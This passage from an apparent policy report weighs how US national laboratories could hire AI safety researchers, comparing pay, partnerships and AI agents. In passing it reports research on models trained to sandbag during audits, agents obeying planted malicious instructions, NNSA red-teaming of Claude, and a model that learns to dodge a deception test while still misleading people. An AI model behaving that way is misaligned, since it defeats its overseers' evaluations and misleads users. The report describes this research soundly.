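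Sandia's traditional strength is uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how wrong a prediction might be. Its Dakota software, which engineers have used since the 1990s, runs a simulation many times with different inputs to measure how much the answer varies. Sandia has no group known for research on the internals of language models.

Berkeley Lab contributes largely through Michael Mahoney, the statistician with posts at the university and the laboratory. He and another Berkeley Lab researcher coauthored a 2025 paper with Argonne staff on how to stop language models from repeating memorized training text. Mansi Sakarvadia, one of the lens study's two lead authors, led the work. The team compared 17 methods, and the best ones found and removed the weights that stored the text. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the three main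 machine learning conferences.

### How much work falls under each aim

No laboratory budget divides research in this way, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on the groups' public work.

| Aim | Examples | Share of the laboratories' public work |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a scientific model's prediction | Los Alamos's weapons-physics group, many science projects | Largest |
| Make a classifier robust | Livermore's scaling study, Oak Ridge's Lantern | Substantial, with established groups |
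| Test a model for dangerous knowledge | Part of SciTrust 2.0, tests done jointly with companies | Small |
| Understand or align a general-purpose model | Pacific Northwest's arithmetic study, the lenses for Llama | Smallest |

The real amount of testing for dangerous knowledge is probably larger, because results about nuclear weapons would be classified.

Only one of the four, understanding and aligning general-purpose models, is simple to compare with the work of outside groups. The next table counts 2025 papers that examined or edited a language model's internals and had at least one author from the organization. It includes workshop papers and papers on a company's own website.

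| Organization | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 laboratories | At least 3 | Rules of arithmetic, the recurrent-depth model, memorized text |
| Anthropic | At least 6 | Tracing a model's steps (two papers), hidden goals, personality traits, introspection, counting characters in a line |
| David Bau's group, Northeastern University | At least 5 | Research software, a shared benchmark, copying words, tracking characters' beliefs, filtering lists |

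These counts are minimums because they come from well-known papers rather than a search of every conference. They probably miss a larger share of the laboratories' papers, because few people follow those closely. Even if the true figure for the laboratories were three times as high, it would be spread over 17 institutions. Laboratory staff led only one of the laboratories' three papers, the one at a workshop, and universities led the other two.

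### A base to build on, or a sign that the field is elsewhere?

In 2026 the field was clearly centered outside the laboratories. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds such research, states in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. Pettyjohn and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that Anthropic can trace computations inside the models it sells. The laboratories, by contrast, have to use models that others release. Livermore's Genesis money goes to other subjects, and the laboratory describes all ten of the Phase I projects it leads as uses of AI in science and computing.

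The existing groups are also small, which is a further reason for caution. PermuFormer, the lens study, and Livermore's scaling study and post-training method together have about nine laboratory authors at three sites, and some of them work mostly on other subjects. If Kailkhura and Bartoldson left Livermore, its work on language model safety might stop.

But these few people also weaken the claim that nobody suitable would work at a laboratory. Kailkhura leads a research area, publishes at the main conferences and works with strong university groups, which is most of what a research lead has to do. His record is in robustness and training methods, so he would still need to work with an experienced interpretability researcher. The Livermore and Pacific Northwest groups have moved toward language models over the past few years without a request from any DOE program.

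The example of Bau's group suggests that a lack of large grants limits interpretability research at the laboratories. Like them, Northeastern University is not a center of AI development and can't match company salaries. But in 2024 the National Science Foundation gave it $9 million to build a service that lets researchers anywhere examine the internals of large open models. A single Phase II award from the Genesis Mission can be that large. No laboratory group has had a comparable grant for interpretability, so the laboratories' small output is weak evidence of what they could do with one.

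## Will safety researchers take lower pay for public work?

Some safety researchers take lower pay for public work. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and pays about as much as a US national laboratory. But its chief scientist and several alignment researchers left in 2026 for a well-funded nonprofit, and some American nonprofits now pay two or three times what a laboratory does. So a laboratory's public mission would probably help more with hiring junior researchers than with hiring research leads.

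### The argument and the reply

Many people who study AI risk chose the subject to prevent a disaster, often before it paid well. If they care more about the outcome than the money, a public employer can hire them for less than a company would pay. A 2020 DOE report, which the National Academies quote, argued that mission can partly offset lower pay in the laboratories' computing jobs.

Scientists in other fields accept lower pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists received from different employers. Employers that let their staff take part in open science offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less. However, a quarter less than a $400,000 company salary is $300,000, still twice the $150,000 a laboratory might pay.

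AI companies also appeal to researchers who want to work on safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and many of its researchers believe that safety work matters most on the newest models. They can work with the weights of those models, and they have more processors than a national laboratory group would get and dozens of colleagues working on the same problems. If they find a way to make a model more honest, the company can use the method in a product within months. A researcher who cares only about reducing risk could reasonably choose Anthropic and take the higher salary as well.

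The case for working for a public employer is strongest for researchers who distrust AI companies or want to do something a company can't, such as advise a government.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. It is the best available test of whether safety researchers will take lower pay for public work, because it hires for nearly the same jobs as a laboratory safety group would. Its *About* page put its funding in mid-2026 at £66 million a year, about 25 times the yearly cost of the ten-person laboratory group described earlier.

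AISI had also recruited senior people from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team.

*Control Red Team*, a September 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, gives the full pay scale for researchers who test whether companies' monitoring systems would catch a misbehaving model. The last column of the table uses an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

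| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$100,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | $113,000–$126,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | $166,000–$180,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | $193,000 |

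Pay at AISI's top three levels falls within the range Livermore advertised for experienced machine learning staff around 2025, and pay at the other two is below it. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top two levels.

The allowance is AISI's most important hiring tool. It makes up almost half of the salary at level 7, and the post is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital jobs. Other public employers in Britain pay much less. In September 2026, for example, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a post on AI and cyber defense.

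AISI can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. New staff need a basic background check before they start, and some roles require more vetting. Intermediate vetting usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, but not citizenship. A US weapons laboratory could not hire many of these candidates for cleared posts.

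British researchers may give up less pay than Americans by taking public work, because salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advertised the same engineering job at $182,000 to $238,000 in San Francisco and £122,000 to £160,000 in London, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The London range is only about 11 percent lower at the same exchange rate. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind also have London offices, so AISI's staff can look for company jobs without moving.

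### What AISI has produced

AISI's work includes interpretability. In December 2025 its researchers and outside colleagues published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second team could not reliably identify those models, even though its methods included examining their internal activity. A company might also have published this disappointing result, but a public institute has no product to protect when it decides what to publish.

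The AI Security Institute has also studied how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The results of its experiments, which involved nearly 77,000 people, appeared in *Science*. In 2026 it found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Other organizations also use AISI's software. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, advertised in 2026 for an engineer to run Inspect, AISI's free tool for evaluating models.

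AISI's record is respectable for a three-year-old institute, and it shows that a government can build a capable safety group while paying roughly what the national laboratories pay. But AISI had unusual political support and a much larger budget than a new group at a national laboratory would have.

### Who left

In his 2026 essay *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area to start a nonprofit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that the nonprofit's founders came from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small alignment research group.

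The nonprofit, now called Resolution, has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though without equity to match the leading companies.

Leung stepped back from full-time work at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, AISI's website also listed Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August, and Henry de Zoete, a longtime government technology adviser, replaced him (UKTN's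 *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

Neither Irving nor Leung left for an AI company or publicly blamed the pay. Their departures suggest that people committed to a mission can stay in the field but still change employers. In October 2026, AISI was still inviting interest in a research director post, according to its *Current openings* page. It has more than 100 technical staff, so it can continue its work while it searches.

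### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart has changed its name, priorities and leaders since 2025. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 it recruited Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic.

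In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as the adoption of AI in the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Some alignment research might fit under secure deployment, but a researcher who had joined in 2024 to study deceptive models could no longer assume that this work was a priority.

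In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI, then replaced him during onboarding with Chris Fall, who had run DOE's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned three months later, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026).

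Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He is known for a 2022 method that uses a language model's internal state to detect whether it treats a statement as true, so he has much of the background a laboratory would want in a research lead. He was willing to take a government job, but the government withdrew it. His case weakens the claim that nobody with this experience would work for the government, though one case can't show how many others would.

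CAISI's staff are civil servants, so the federal ceilings described earlier apply to them. The General Schedule maximum of $197,200 is only slightly above AISI's top advertised salary, even though American companies usually pay more than British ones. No current headcount for CAISI appears to be public, so it is hard to compare the two institutes' success in hiring. Federal agencies can generally hire only US citizens, while AISI can also hire people who are not British citizens.

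CAISI has still done useful technical work. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Evaluation research like this fits CAISI's focus on China better than a long-term interpretability program would.

### Nonprofits that pay company salaries

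Some safety nonprofits now pay base salaries as high as a company's, although people often cite such nonprofits as evidence that researchers will give up money for the cause. The table uses job advertisements from METR and Timaeus, the Apollo listing mentioned above, and *Redwood Research*, a page on the career advice website 80,000 Hours.

| Employer | Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, 2025 | Research and engineering posts | $70,000–$140,000 |
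| Apollo Research, San Francisco, 2026 | Red-team engineer | $182,000–$238,000 |
| METR, 2026 | Researcher | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, 2026 | Infrastructure engineer | $286,000–$429,000 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Empirical researcher | $350,000–$850,000 |

Redwood studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. Its pay range for researchers is higher at both ends than the one Anthropic advertised in 2025. It also offered an IT systems administrator $250,000 to $300,000, more than Livermore's top advertised salary for experienced machine learning staff.

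METR has also raised its pay. In 2024 it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. In 2026 it offered researchers $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying exceptional people much more, according to its listing *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The two jobs may differ somewhat. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies.

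Nonprofit staff still give up equity. Suppose a company offers a researcher a salary of $400,000 and $500,000 a year in equity. A METR salary of $350,000 would be 61 percent less than the total, and a national laboratory salary of $150,000 would be 83 percent less. Joining METR therefore shows that a researcher will accept a large pay cut, but not that they would accept the larger one at a national laboratory.

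Timaeus is better evidence, because its advertised pay was at or below laboratory levels even for a research lead. But Timaeus researchers then helped found Resolution, which pays more. Researchers may accept a low salary while a small group is the only place they can do the work they want, and move when another group offers both the work and better pay.

Apollo is a less clear case because it also sells a product. According to Apollo Research's *Security Engineer*, the product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents for businesses. Some of Apollo's staff may therefore be there for the commercial prospects as well as the research.

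These employers would be serious competitors for a laboratory. A researcher who wants to leave OpenAI for public-interest work can go to METR, a few miles from Berkeley Lab, and earn perhaps twice what the lab would pay. METR can also apply for H-1B visas without the lottery (METR, 2026), so the advantage Berkeley Lab has over companies in hiring foreign researchers doesn't extend to METR.

### What researchers say about their choices

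There seems to be no good survey of how safety researchers weigh pay against other parts of a job. The available evidence comes from essays and career choices, mostly those of well-known people who could afford to take a risk.

Irving gives the most detailed account of moving from a company to a government. He joined AISI because he thought technical safety research was too slow, coordination between AI developers and the rest of society lacked resources, and governments had a large part to play in that coordination. He expected to advise on policy and largely give up technical research, because he believed the best safety research needed a company's models and computers.

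He later called that belief "a bad take". He thinks some work, such as large-scale reinforcement learning or research that needs full access to the newest models' weights, does go most smoothly inside a company. But company safety teams tend to choose from a narrow set of approaches, partly because of groupthink, which leaves a lot for independent researchers to try. He also found that friction with the rest of government eased as AISI produced results.

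Irving was recruiting for AISI when he wrote this, so he had a reason to be generous. But his point about independent research is more credible because he then founded an independent group instead of returning to DeepMind or OpenAI.

Some researchers who left OpenAI over safety joined another AI company, and others started nonprofits. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman moved there too. Daniel Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he believed refusing would cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep the equity. Miles Brundage founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

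Leike's and Schulman's moves support the view that researchers who want to work on safety can do so at another company. Kokotajlo's case shows that some people will risk most of their wealth on principle. It would be unwise for a laboratory to plan its hiring around people like him, but one or two could be enough to lead a group.

### What a laboratory could offer

AISI attracts researchers partly by offering access that a national laboratory doesn't automatically have. AISI staff test several companies' models before release, and its control team studies monitoring systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some nonprofits have similar access. METR has begun to place researchers inside AI companies to investigate incidents and test the companies' monitoring, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. A laboratory that could study only public models would be less attractive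 than AISI or METR to someone who wants to examine the newest systems.

Influence on government matters too. Within days of starting work, Irving helped with the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. In November 2026 AISI's directors published a letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). A researcher at Argonne would usually have a longer route to senior officials, through the laboratory's management and DOE.

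A laboratory can attract researchers with very large computers, scientists from many fields and, at some sites, experts who know whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. These advantages would probably appeal most to researchers who want to work on open models for several years and publish what they find, and less to those who think the next model release is the most urgent problem.

A laboratory would need a good group to attract safety researchers. Irving praises AISI's "deep bench" of colleagues and tells junior researchers that experienced leaders will mentor them. The first person to join a laboratory group would have no such colleagues. A laboratory could make the job more attractive by hiring three or four people together, including a lead whom the others already want to work with.

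### When political priorities change

Researchers who accept lower pay for a particular mission have a reason to leave if the government changes it. In February 2025 Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The change was less drastic than the new name suggests, since the institute still listed alignment and control among its research areas in 2026.

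The Turing Institute, which had worked on subjects such as health and the environment, had a harder time. In 2025 Kyle warned that it could lose £100 million in public funding unless it did more for defense. Staff discontent led to a complaint to the charity regulator, and the chief executive then resigned that September, according to BusinessCloud. The institute had other management problems, so the push toward defense may not explain all of the discontent.

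A national laboratory has some protection from sudden changes because its operating contractor employs the staff, but DOE can still redirect the money. A lead who had turned down company equity to study deception would want a written commitment to that subject for several years, and would probably leave if a new sponsor wanted better models of fusion plasma instead.

### Weapons work

Some AI researchers object to military work strongly enough to act on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract expire. In 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. When AISI announced a partnership with the British defense ministry's research laboratory in 2025, AI Now, an American research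 institute, warned about the risks of using advanced AI in defense.

People with these objections would be hard to recruit to Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, even for unclassified research in a separate building. They would have colleagues who design nuclear weapons, and outsiders might assume that the safety group helped.

But national security attracts other researchers. AISI presents work with national security experts as a benefit of the job, and Beaumont moved there from GCHQ. Someone who worries that AI could help a terrorist build a bomb might find Livermore more interesting than Anthropic, because a cleared evaluator at Livermore can check a model's answers against the real science.

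Researchers who object to weapons have less reason to avoid Berkeley, Argonne or Oak Ridge, where most research is civilian. Some may still refuse to work for any part of a department that builds warheads, so a laboratory should tell candidates early who would pay for the group and what else that sponsor funds.

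## Can company partnerships or AI agents stand in for in-house experts?

Company partnerships and AI agents could replace some of the engineers in a laboratory safety group, but probably not its research leads. Companies already give the laboratories models, computing and technical help. But a laboratory still needs its own expert to judge whether a partner's results are sound, especially when the partner made the model being studied. AI agents now do well on safety problems where results can be scored reliably, but models are poor at telling promising research proposals from weak ones.

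### What the companies have promised

The Genesis Mission Consortium began in February 2026 so that companies and public researchers could pool their expertise. Wilkinson reports that it grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November.

In October, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google each pledged $150 million, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026). The other six partners therefore pledged $400 million between them. Total pledges had reached $2.5 billion by late November.

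The laboratories will share these resources with more than a dozen federal agencies. When the companies made the pledges, it was unclear how they would reserve computing for scientists, because paying customers already wanted more than cloud providers could supply.

Laboratories can't pay salaries with computing credits. If they could, Anthropic's $150 million would fund the ten-person safety group described earlier for more than 40 years at laboratory pay. Credits would also help interpretability researchers less than evaluators, because interpretability researchers need a model's weights.

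Under a multi-year agreement with DOE, Anthropic has also promised engineers who will help apply Claude to energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, according to a summary titled *Working with the US Department of Energy*. They could teach laboratory staff a lot about building software around a language model, but their task is to make Claude useful to scientists, not to look for its faults.

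### Who did the work

The table covers three earlier projects.

| Project | What the company did | What laboratory or NNSA staff did | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model at Los Alamos | Trained and deployed the model | Provided the supercomputer and the research problems | Announcements, with no research result |
| Tests of AI help in biology laboratories | Supplied models and helped develop the tests | Helped develop the tests | A description, with no scores |
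| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Built and deployed it | Attacked Claude, listed warning signs and checked the labels | Accuracy figures, without the test prompts |

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU processors. By August, o3 was running there on a classified network for all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed work on plutonium aging and on guardrails against biological threats among the machine's planned uses. Any results on plutonium may well be secret, so the lack of publications doesn't show that the model was useless.

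The weights of o3 are presumably stored on Venado, so an interpretability researcher with a security clearance could in principle study the internals of a leading company's model. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has described any such research, and OpenAI would probably have to agree to it.

Laboratory staff have also tested OpenAI's models. According to an OpenAI timeline, Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model, in October 2024, and 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried OpenAI's models in February 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says the scientists set problems from their own fields and commented on the answers. A day of such testing can show a fusion physicist where a chatbot makes mistakes about plasma, but not why it makes them.

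The nuclear classifier is the most relevant of the three to safety. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure setting. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations harmful or harmless. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, then revised the classifier after NNSA checked its labels.

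In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. About 73 percent of the prompts must therefore have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would flag none of 80 about one time in eleven. At that rate, it would raise 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

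The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began using it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, it flagged some of their questions. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless. But a collection of public facts can be classified, as with the test questions described earlier. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA and Anthropic did not disclose the results of NNSA's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders can't settle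 the argument.

### Why a laboratory needs its own experts

In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's own research not only produces new ideas but also gives its staff enough background to recognize good ideas from outside and use them. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A firm that stops doing research in a field may therefore become worse at buying research in that field.

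The laboratories' best partnerships fit this argument. Berkeley's chemists could judge the OMol25 calculations that Meta ran, and NNSA's weapons experts could tell Anthropic which questions were dangerous. But noticing that 80 harmless prompts are too few takes experience in testing machine learning systems, which expertise in weapons does not provide.

Interpretability needs more specialized judgment. Suppose a company offers a laboratory a detector that catches 95 percent of a model's lies. A good statistician would ask how many detectors the company tried before it chose this one. An experienced interpretability researcher would also ask whether the model was instructed to tell the lies used in the test. If it was, the detector might be responding to role-play and could miss lies the model tells without instruction. Without such a researcher, the laboratory would largely have to trust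 the company's claim.

One or two people could do this for a whole laboratory. They would need to keep doing research themselves, since methods change quickly and someone who only reviews other people's work falls behind.

### When the partner made the model

A company could lose customers or face a lawsuit if its chatbot turns out to deceive users, whereas Meta had nothing to lose if a molecule in OMol25 proved unstable. The company also decides which version of the model outsiders may study, for how long, and whether they can see the weights. Even if it never interferes, researchers who depend on one company may avoid the questions most likely to end their access.

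DOE's funding rules can increase this dependence. Large teams applying to the $293 million Genesis competition had to have a private-sector partner. A safety group seeking one of the bigger awards would have needed such a partner, and the obvious candidates are the companies whose models it would study.

The group could protect itself by agreeing with the company in writing, before the work starts, on a fixed version of the model, a minimum period of access and the right to publish. The company could still check papers for trade secrets by a set deadline. The group could also do most of its research on open models, so that losing a partner would end only one project.

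The company Lucid Computing made a proposal to the Department of Energy that may help with access to weights. Partners would use processors that can prove what software they are running and keep data confidential. Laboratory staff might then run approved experiments on a company's model without being able to copy it. But interpretability researchers often change their experiments, so slow approval would remove much of the benefit.

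### Did the Anthropic dispute cut off any laboratory?

No public report describes a laboratory losing access to Claude because of Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products and gave them six months to phase them out.

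Claude was then available throughout Livermore and at Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In March, an NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Anthropic sued that month and named DOE among the defendants (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

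A preliminary injunction paused the phase-out. FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* reported that DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in July that the department could keep using Claude for some time because it had bought the tool in 2024. DOE's inventory of AI uses listed trials of Claude for coding at Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest. These listings don't prove that staff had daily access, and it is unclear whether the joint work on nuclear safeguards continued.

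A separate government action did interrupt service. In June the government imposed export controls on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it would disable them for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The restrictions ended after some weeks (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Any laboratory group studying either model would have had to stop or switch to another. Also in June, the Pentagon dispute caused parts of the National Security Agency to lose access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

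Alder (2026) reports in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law, which lets the Pentagon bar Claude from Defense Department work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Because the laboratories do some work for the Pentagon, a Livermore researcher might be free to use Claude on a DOE project but not on a Pentagon project.

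DOE has responded by offering its employees models from more companies. That works for writing code, where one good model can replace another, but it would not help a study of how Claude represents its goals, which requires Claude itself.

### AI agents as engineers

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do much of a research engineer's work. In the experiment on lying described earlier, an agent could write the code that records the model's activity, train the sparse autoencoder and restart the job when it reached the queue's time limit. It could also adapt a tool written for Nvidia chips to Frontier's AMD chips.

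Each person's full cost to the laboratory is $324,000 a year. If agents let four people do the work of the group's eight researchers and engineers, the laboratory would save about $1.3 million a year, minus the cost of running the agents, which the companies' credits might cover. On a classified network, the group could use only models that already run there, such as o3 on Venado.

Agents can do more than engineering when the problem is well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

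The agents beat experts at devising methods, which weakens the case that a laboratory needs many senior people. But there was already a way to measure each failure, so the agents could try a method, check whether the score improved and try another. Someone still has to decide which failures matter and notice when a method improves the score without improving the model. For example, a model might learn to avoid the phrases that a deception test looks for but keep misleading people with different wording. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones.

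### Can agents choose the research?

Models have done badly at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, random guessing would score as well as the best model about one time in 25.

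Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, she found that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research later succeeded. Experts can all miss the same thing, and a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. Still, a laboratory that let a model choose its projects would have no good evidence that the choices were better than random, and without a research lead it might not find out for years whether they were.

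Faster engineering also helps less when judgment takes up much of a project's time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 go to engineering and 30 to choosing experiments and interpreting results. If agents do the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 37 days. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would still take 30. Supercomputing staff know this limit as Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the speedup of the whole program.

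Agents also complicate the conflict of interest with partners. If a group used Claude to find faults in Claude, Anthropic would supply both the model being studied and much of the research work, and the agents might share the weaknesses they were looking for. The group could repeat the important steps with agents built on an open model.

### Visitors from companies

A company researcher visiting for one or two years could bring a laboratory the judgment it lacks. The company could keep paying the researcher's salary and equity, so the laboratory wouldn't have to match them. The laboratory would provide a desk, computing and colleagues.

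One respondent to DOE's 2026 request for ideas, Princeton Satellite Systems, wanted industry to initiate and direct research at the laboratories. That arrangement may suit a battery maker, but in AI safety research it would let a company choose which questions researchers study about its own model.

A visitor from OpenAI might hold shares worth millions of dollars, which would be a reason to judge OpenAI's models leniently and Anthropic's harshly. The laboratory should therefore keep visitors out of tests of their employer's models and its competitors', give them no say over what others publish, and state in each paper who paid them. These rules would limit how much visitors can help, since visitors know commercial models best. Confidentiality agreements may also stop a visitor from explaining why an idea failed at the company, which is often what a new group most needs to know.

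Visitors could still supervise experiments on open models and train junior staff. They would help most at a laboratory that had already hired a permanent lead, because a group run by a visitor would lose its leader after a year or two.

Laboratory engineers could also spend time in a company's safety team, though, as with entrepreneurial leave, some might not come back.
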